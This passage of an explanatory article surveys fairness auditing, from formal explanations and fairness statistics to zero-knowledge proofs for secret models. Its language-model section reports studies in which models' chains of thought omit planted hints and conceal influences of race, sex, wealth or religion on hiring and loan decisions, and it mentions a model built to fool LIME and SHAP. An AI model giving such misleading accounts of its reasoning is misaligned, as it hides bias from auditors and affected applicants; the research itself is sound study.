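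Under the second theorem, the attack that hid discrimination from LIME and SHAP would also fail. The model in that attack used race for real defendants and harmless inputs for artificial ones. Because sufficient reasons have to hold for every possible input, race would still appear in a sufficient reason for at least one decision. Finding that decision may require checking the whole model, since the reasons for a handful of decisions may not include race.

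The result is different if the protected feature is the applicant's group. The formula doesn't use group, so no sufficient reason contains it, and the test correctly finds no bias in the decisions or the classifier. This result, like SHAP's zero attribution for group, is compatible with the 30-percentage-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

Treating postcode as protected reveals the cause of the gap between the groups but doesn't measure its size. Half of the decisions in each group are biased by this criterion, although most of the biased decisions are approvals in group A and refusals in group B. If half of each group had a favoured postcode, the lender would approve 75% of both groups, but every decision about a low-income applicant would still count as biased. The auditor also has to know that postcode should be treated as protected.

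### Computational cost

How hard it is to compute a formal explanation depends on the kind of model. For a decision tree, a program can compute all the contrastive explanations of a decision in polynomial time, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). Darwiche and Hirth convert a classifier into a logical circuit and can then test a decision for bias without listing its sufficient reasons, of which there may be exponentially many. But the circuit itself may be exponentially large.

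Formal explanations are much harder to compute for neural networks. Researchers often describe a network's size by its number of ReLUs, simple units that output zero for any negative input. When Huang and Marques-Silva published their method, formal explanations were feasible for networks with a few tens of ReLUs. They extended this to 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks have only five inputs, so each explanation took five queries, but Huang and Marques-Silva allowed up to 80 minutes for each one.

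Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the checker often runs out of time. The usual solution is to keep any unresolved feature in the explanation. This preserves the guarantee, but the explanation may no longer be minimal. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) applied this approach to a network with about 230,000 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits. The explanation for one image covered too much of the image to be useful.

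De Palma and colleagues propose sorting features into three categories instead: those the checker has proved can vary safely, those for which it has found a change that flips the prediction, and those it has not resolved. Unresolved features can still vary while the checker examines the next ones, which makes it easier to find changes that flip the prediction. For the same digit, the pixels in the second category covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change of shape.

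*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time by clearing many features together. Testing features separately and then freeing all that pass is unsafe. In the example of the two credit ratings, each can safely vary by 0.10 while the other is fixed, but the two cannot safely vary that much together. FAME therefore calculates a limit on the combined effect of a batch. The limit may overestimate that effect but never underestimates it, so any batch that passes is safe to free.

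The table compares an earlier method, VeriX+, with a combined method that uses FAME to clear features first and then runs VeriX+ on the rest. The figures are averages over images with non-empty explanations.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 seconds | 224 features, 14 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 seconds | 114 features, 34 seconds |
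| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 seconds | 333 features, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 seconds | 322 features, 138 seconds |

The combination was faster on three of the four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on small colour photographs. These explanations come with a guarantee but may not be minimal.

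### Explanations that people can read

Even with a proof, a list of 114 pixels doesn't help a person much to understand why a network recognised a digit. Huang and Marques-Silva call the size of explanations a major challenge for the field, since people can reason about only a few things at a time.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain predictions with concepts instead of pixels in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase all other concepts from the network's internal representation of the image. In their examples, "harbour" is enough for the model to recognise a ship, and "forest" is enough for a deer. These explanations are much easier to read than sets of pixels, and they could warn a developer that the model identifies ships by their surroundings.

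However, the guarantee is weaker. To avoid checking every combination of concepts, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. They report evidence for this assumption but haven't proved it, and they acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others in practice.

### What the proofs cover

An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has. Suppose a lender approves applicants who are at least 21 and have spent at least ten years in the same job. For a 40-year-old with 15 years in the same job, the only abductive explanation consists of both features, because the model would refuse a 15-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Among real applicants, the years in the job would be enough to guarantee approval, so age never changes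 the decision. If age is protected, Darwiche and Hirth's criterion still counts this approval as biased.

These errors can only overstate a feature's influence. A proof that a feature can't flip a decision also holds for real people, because they are among the inputs it covers. But when a feature can flip a decision, it may do so only for inputs that match no real person.

Some proofs also cover more cases than others. Without a distance limit, {H} guarantees approval for every applicant with a high income. With a distance limit, an explanation covers only inputs close to the original, so proofs about a hundred test images don't guarantee anything about a new one. The distance in the FAME experiments was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, which allows only slight changes in each pixel. The side markers that misled the COVID-19 models changed some pixels much more than that. A tester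 could let the marker's pixels take any value and use a checker to determine whether the diagnosis can change. A proof that it can't would be much stronger evidence than a heatmap, but it would apply only to that X-ray and to a marker in that position.

Formal explanations prove which of the named inputs can change a decision, but not whether the decision is good. For example, if a lender approves everyone, the explanation is empty for every applicant at any distance. The lender's model is perfectly stable, but it approves people who will never repay. The original loan model has the same problem if a recession makes high earners less likely to repay, because the explanation {H} remains valid and the lender keeps approving every applicant with a high income.

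## Stated reasons and internal analysis in language models

Programs that prove formal explanations have handled networks far smaller than modern language models, which may have hundreds of billions of parameters. For language models, people instead use the reasons the model writes out, called its chain of thought, and analyze its activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as it processes a text. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, often in a separate text before the final answer.

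A model's written reasons could be useful for checking its fairness and robustness if they faithfully describe how it reached its output. A reader could then see in the text that the model rejected an applicant because of her sex, or answered an exam question by copying a leaked answer.

### Planted hints

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something to a question that they expect to change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues attributed an answer to a supposed expert or arranged the answers in a pattern. These additions systematically influenced the models, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

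In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long and careful argument doesn't show that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training made a model rely on hints more often, it still mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

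Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A case counted only if the model switched to that option. The five text hints produced 10,276 such cases. Young then measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a strict judge and decided whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer. In the second, a panel of three language models judged the cases in which a keyword search found no match.

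| What the hint claimed | Cases | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
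| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Disclosure rates under the strict judge ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader criterion.

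The two columns differ because a chain of thought can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two scoring methods on the same cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the panel method counted 883 cases as disclosure that the strict judge did not, and the reverse happened in only two cases. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. The rise from 25% or 39% to about 70% is therefore not evidence that newer models are more open about their reasons.

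Whether people see a disclosure also depends on which text they read. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. A loan applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

Young's figures also show how much a reader can infer when a model doesn't disclose a hint. The model switched to the hinted option in 34% of the 29,880 runs with the five text hints. The strict judge found no disclosure in 3,115 of the switched runs. Even if the model never acknowledged the hint in the runs where it didn't switch, at least 14% of the runs without disclosure had switched. The absence of disclosure therefore lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer from 34% to no less than 14%.

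### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A language model's computation is spread over many components, so any short verbal account leaves things out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other steps that led to the answer.

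Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small models. The hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful, and they applied two other tests to those chains. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other retrains the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed one of these two tests.

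Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples disclosed it was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of marks beside the answers, extra samples made little difference.

The 90% figure can reflect a low disclosure rate per sample, because a model that discloses a hint in only 13% of its samples has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An applicant normally receives one explanation, but an auditor could sample many, and a single disclosure is enough to start an investigation.

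The two alternative tests show that the written reasoning contributed to the answer, but this doesn't establish that the model is fair. A hiring model's remarks about experience could contribute to a rejection while the applicant's sex contributed too. For someone checking for discrimination, leaving out sex is a failure whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

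### Reasons that leave out sex, wealth and religion

Exam hints are artificial, but a model's explanations can also leave out the influence of a personal characteristic such as sex. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

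Their method extends this comparison to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with each one changed or removed. The researchers then calculate

faithfulness = correlation between (effect of each concept on the answers) and (how often the explanations cite it)

A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

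Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 ambiguous questions from a task that Turpin and colleagues designed to elicit hidden social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. The question is who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect. Matton and colleagues believe that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity.

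Across the 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the ranking is uncertain. The scores also don't reflect what the explanations concealed. GPT-3.5's more often concealed social bias, and GPT-4o's more often concealed safety measures. An instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make the explanations more faithful. On 30 medical exam questions, all three models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

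Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automatically searched for unstated factors in the hiring, loan and university admission decisions of seven models. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and edits each application to strengthen or weaken those attributes. The search flags an attribute if changing it shifts the decisions significantly and the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

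In the loan task, adding one sentence about religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved. The search also found attributes that nobody had listed in advance. For example, two of Google's Gemma models preferred formally written loan applications.

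Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes added that an applicant's background was irrelevant. Such a remark is no better evidence of fairness than silence, and Arcuschin and colleagues report that Grok's underlying biases still exist.

These results have weaknesses. The automatic edits can change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed edits. About a third of the effects that the search flagged have confidence intervals that include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, including some that may be legitimate.

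### Simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied both the stated reasons and the activations of models that screen job applicants. They gave the models each of 111 real information technology résumés several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The gap between two groups is the difference in their interview rates on these otherwise identical résumés.

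Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. With a bare hiring prompt, the warnings worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: a company name, job locations, text about company culture from the public careers pages of Meta or General Motors, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

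With Meta's details, the gap between Black and White candidates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a short chain of thought removed these gaps, but adding an instruction to be highly selective brought them back. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, details and warning. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted the statements.

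In another test, the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Even without names, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The college served as a proxy for race, though it may also signal prestige or region.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the models' stated justifications. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its reasoning acknowledged this. One of these résumés described about 20 years of military and government IT work. Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the résumé had a Black woman's name, but cited a lack of modern technology experience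 and rejected the candidate when it had a White man's name.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that chains of thought may be more faithful when a task is too hard to solve without them. Screening a résumé is easier, and almost any résumé can support a plausible argument for or against the candidate. If they are right, stated reasons are less reliable in tasks like hiring, where people especially want them as evidence of fairness.

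Newer models may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. But the prompts contained little more than the firm's name, the job title and the location, with no text about company culture and no instruction to be selective. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with simple prompts, so GPT-5.4-mini's result may not hold in a realistic setting. The models answered in one word, so the study contains no stated reasons to check.

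### Editing the activations

Warnings in the prompt had failed, so Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal computation. They worked with four models whose weights are public.

1. They ran the model on a synthetic set of short decision scenarios and averaged its activations separately for the two groups, for example White and Black candidates.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result. This gives a direction u in the space of activations that corresponds to race.
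3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model screened real résumés, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average position along the race direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.4 both move to 2, and the rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex, in every layer and at every word. They first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

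The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced the gaps when college affiliations signalled race, although the race direction came from scenarios that used names and explicit statements. The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
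|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Averaged over the four warnings, none of the four models had a race gap above 11 points with Meta's details, and gaps by sex were generally smaller. Raising one group to the other's rate lifts the average by half the gap, so closing both gaps would probably add no more than about 11 points, whereas the edit added 13.5. An employer who used the edited model would get fairer but noticeably less selective decisions.

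Comparing paired candidates revealed the bias and showed that the edit had worked, while the edit itself came from analyzing activations. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use this analysis for detection, by looking for internal signs that a model with no gap under simple prompts would develop one under realistic prompts. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and attempts to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents GPT-4o over the internet can't apply it.

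### Internal analysis as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that internal analysis could become a way of evaluating models in its own right. Two models can get the same test scores through different mechanisms, one sound and the other a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Analysing these mechanisms could help developers repair a known fault, detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and predict failures that nobody has seen yet. Lee and colleagues attach a standard to each use, asking that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

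Their main example is a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a particular neuron causes the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. The training data fit both interpretations, so the analyst has to test the neuron on sentences where the two predict different responses, such as one about a female doctor.

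Many current methods fail this kind of test. Lee and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to match the features to concepts. In one study, a feature that controlled refusals in chat did not generalise to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also affect several behaviours at once, or work on some inputs and fail on similar ones.

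Sparse autoencoders have shown promise with spurious signals when the signal is simple and the data are scarce or corrupted, but Lee and colleagues report that they often fail on data unlike the model's training data, "frequently returning null results". They trace the underlying problem to standard training, which minimises the average error and so rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. Larger models or more varied data may not remove the problem.

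Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards. Concept bottleneck models must predict concepts named by experts and then derive the answer from them. Attention maps show which words the model weighted most heavily. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property from the model's activations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
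| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards, so by Lee and colleagues' argument, internal analysis would count as evaluation only if its methods improved.

In the hiring experiment, the claim that a certain direction carries information about race into the decision was falsifiable, because resetting that direction could have left the gaps on real résumés unchanged. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan on two small models cut bias by only about half and generalised poorly to other prompts. The later edit worked on four models and in several hiring settings, which is good evidence that the direction matters and that resetting it helps. Predicting which models would become biased is harder, and the results on that were inconclusive.

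A failed search is much harder to interpret. Suppose a bank analyses a language model's activations on its loan files and finds no feature for race that affects decisions. The model may not use race, or the method may not work on loan files. The bank could tell these apart by building copies of the model with a known bias and checking whether the search finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own method, which examines only inputs and outputs. They instructed a model to apply 40 secret biases, and the method found 34 of them.

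## How fairness is tested without explanations

Karvonen and Marks measured hiring gaps by comparing models' decisions on paired résumés, without learning why the models decided as they did. An auditor can test almost any model in a similar way. Measuring group fairness requires the model's decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, a record of what happened afterwards.

### Five measures on the loan model

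Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender that scores income and postcode. In group A, 800 would repay a loan, and in group B, 700 would.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 760 | 490 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 210 |
| Would default, approved | 140 | 110 |
| Would default, refused | 60 | 190 |
| All approved | 900 | 600 |

Demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, requires equal approval rates. The four-fifths ratio turns this into a pass mark. Guidelines that US agencies issued for hiring in 1978 treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate:

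lower approval rate / higher approval rate ≥ 0.8

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. Let D be 1 if the lender approves the applicant, and Y be 1 if the applicant would repay. The measure then requires

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this measure together with a stricter one, equalised odds. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among the people who would default:

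P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Calibration starts from the model's score and asks whether a given score means the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, B) for every score s

The table of applicants contains decisions but no scores, so it allows only a coarse version of calibration called predictive parity, which compares groups by the share of their approved applicants who repay.

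| Measure | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 90% | 60% | Gap of 30 points |
| Four-fifths ratio | Approval rate | 90% | 60% | 0.67, below 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among those who would repay | 95% | 70% | Gap of 25 points |
| Equalised odds | Also the approval rate among those who would default | 70% | 37% | Further gap of 33 points |
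| Predictive parity | Repayment rate among the approved | 84% | 82% | Gap of 3 points |

The lender fails four tests by a wide margin and nearly passes the fifth. It could truthfully announce that its approved loans perform almost equally well in both groups, which would be fairwashing with a statistic instead of an explanation. But among refused applicants, 40% in group A and 52.5% in group B would have repaid.

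A real lender couldn't complete the table of applicants, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure equal opportunity, it has to estimate their outcomes or approve some low-scoring applicants at random and see whether they repay. A recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of what matters, as when a health algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were.

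Demographic parity can be tested without outcome data, but accurate decisions can fail the test. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, permits a perfect classifier when the groups' outcomes differ. If 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would satisfy equalised odds and pass the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.875, but would miss demographic parity by 10 points. None of these measures shows whether past discrimination caused the difference in repayment.

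### How many applicants a test needs

A measured gap partly reflects which people happened to apply. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

gap ± 1.96 × √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

where p is a group's approval rate and n is its number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin is 3.6 points, so the interval for the 30-point gap runs from about 26 to 34 points. With 50 in each group and the same approval rates, the margin is 16 points and the interval runs from about 14 to 46. That is still clear evidence of a gap, but if the approval rates were 80% and 70%, a sample of 50 per group could not distinguish the gap from chance.

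The same calculation gives the 2.8-point gap in predictive parity an interval from about −1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The four-fifths ratio does not account for sample size. An employer that selects 5 of 50 men and 3 of 50 women has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, although selecting two more women would have made the rates equal. Auditors therefore need a confidence interval as well as the ratio. Even a large sample describes only the period it comes from, so a lender has to measure again after deploying the model.

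### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a system for scoring criminal defendants, is the best-known case of a model that passes one fairness test and fails another. In 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that the scores were biased against Black defendants. They compared the scores of defendants in one Florida county with what those defendants did over the next two years. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity.

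| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on the second and third rows, and Northpointe's on the last. Both sets of figures come from the same data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders labelled higher risk, and v the share of people with that label who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get the label, f, is then fixed:

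f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

The formula follows from counting. A fraction pt of the group are correctly labelled as reoffenders, and a fraction (1 − p)f are non-reoffenders wrongly given that label. Together they make up everyone with the label, so the two fractions must be in the ratio v to 1 − v.

Suppose COMPAS had labelled 72% of reoffenders in each group as higher risk, and 63% of the people with that label in each group had reoffended. The formula then gives f = 44% for Black defendants, whose reoffending rate was 51%, and f = 27% for White defendants, whose rate was 39%. Equalising the first two measures would still leave a 17-point gap in f.

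Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions, which are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

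The same constraint applies to the lender. If it changed its model so that group B matched group A on both equal opportunity and predictive parity, it would approve 41% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 70% in group A.

A test of fairness therefore needs a measure that someone has chosen and can defend. For a defendant held in jail because of a wrong label, f matters most. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* suggests equal opportunity for cases where wrongly denying someone a good outcome is worse than wrongly granting it. These are judgments about harm, which neither explaining the model nor collecting more data can settle.

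### Paired and counterfactual tests

Researchers have long used paired testing, in which they send employers or landlords matched applications that differ in one characteristic. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar résumés with Black-sounding names. The method is easy to apply to a model, because the tester can submit the same application twice and change only one characteristic.

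Pairs also make a test more precise, since differences between applicants cancel out. Suppose that a tester submits 1,000 pairs and the two versions get different decisions in 100 of them. In 70 of these the model approves only the version from group A, and in 30 only the version from group B. The gap is 4 points, and its standard error is

√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

where b = 70, c = 30 and n = 1,000. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 6 points. If 1,000 unrelated people from each group had applied and the lender had approved 62% and 58% of them, the gap would also be 4 points, but the interval would run from just below zero to about 8.

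A paired test is precise, but it detects only the effect of what the tester changes. In the loan model, a test that changes only the applicant's group shows no effect. Changing the postcode alters the decision for every applicant with a low income, but the tester has to suspect that the postcode matters before testing it.

Counterfactual testing also changes whatever would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group. This requires assumptions about causes. If the tester assumes that group membership influences where people live but not their income, the counterfactual version of an applicant from group B has an 80% chance of a favoured postcode instead of 20%. The expected approval rate for group B rises from 60% to 90%, which exposes the whole gap. If the tester instead assumes that group membership has no influence on where people live, the postcode stays the same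 and the test shows no gap, even though the lender's decisions have not changed.

A program can also search for discriminatory pairs. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, cites one such tool, Themis, built by Angell and colleagues. The basic procedure is to generate an applicant, change the protected attribute, run the model on both versions and record any difference. If 3,000 random pairs produce no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all such pairs would produce a difference.

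A search like this covers far more cases than a person reading explanations can. In the COMPAS data that Dodge and colleagues used, changing race reversed the prediction for 23 of 1,015 defendants. A program that changed the race of 200 of these defendants, chosen at random, would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one reversal.

However, the generated applicants may be unrealistic. A model built to behave well on artificial cases, like the one that fooled LIME and SHAP, could pass the search and still discriminate against real people. Test cases made by changing only one attribute of a real applicant are harder for such a model to distinguish from real ones.

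### Proofs that no discriminatory pair exists

A search that finds nothing leaves open the possibility that it missed something. For small models, a program can prove that there is nothing to find. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, do this for individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar outcomes. For one applicant x*, their certificate is a distance ε such that

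for every x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, ignoring sensitive features, then f(x) = f(x*)

Within that distance, no change to the sensitive features can alter the decision, even in combination with changes to the other features.

For example, suppose a lender approves people in group A with an income of at least 40 thousand and people in group B with at least 45 thousand. An applicant from group B with an income of 52 thousand is 12 thousand above the cutoff for group A and 7 thousand above the cutoff for group B. The certificate is the smaller number, 7 thousand. An applicant from group A with 42 thousand gets no guarantee, because the lender would refuse the same person if they were in group B.

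Robustness checkers calculate the distance to the nearest change of decision, so Yadav and colleagues could adapt an existing checker and run it once for each combination of sensitive values. The distance their version reports may be smaller than the true one but is never larger. An applicant can therefore rely on the certificate, although the model may be fairer than certified.

These proofs share the limits of other proofs about neural networks. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes FairProof's networks as very small, with two hidden layers of eight and two units and 130 parameters. The certificate also covers only the named sensitive features, so the loan model would receive a positive certificate for every applicant despite its 30-point gap.

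### Checking a model that stays secret

Lenders usually refuse to publish their models, and an auditor who sees only selected answers can't be sure that the lender uses the same model for everyone. FairProof and related cryptographic systems offer a way to check a model that is kept secret.

A commitment is a string that the lender publishes before the audit. It reveals nothing about the model, but the lender can't later produce a different model that matches the same string. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the lender prove a statement about the committed model without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

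In FairProof, the lender proves that it calculated an applicant's certificate correctly. On a standard German credit dataset, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Each customer could check their own certificate without seeing the model's weights.

Franzese and colleagues apply the same tools to group fairness. The statement to prove is

|P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| ≤ θ

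where θ is a public limit. The process has three phases:

1. The lender commits to a model and proves that it meets the limit on a private calibration dataset.
2. The lender answers real applicants. Each applicant sends the auditor a commitment to their own query, so the lender can't alter the records later.
3. The lender proves that its answers to real applicants also met the limit. The auditor checks a random sample of them to confirm that they came from the committed model.

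The second and third phases prevent a lender from passing with an easy dataset, or from passing with one model and then using another. The sample stops growing once the number of applicants is large, and *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 7,600 answers out of a million. Franzese and colleagues report that each answer in the audit took an average of 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

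FairZK calculates a limit on the gap from the secret weights and public statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes, without running the model on individual people. For a linear model, multiplying each weight by the difference between the groups' averages is enough, and this calculation gave the loan model's gap of 0.18 in average scores. Neural networks need looser limits that account for every layer. Zhang and colleagues took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters.

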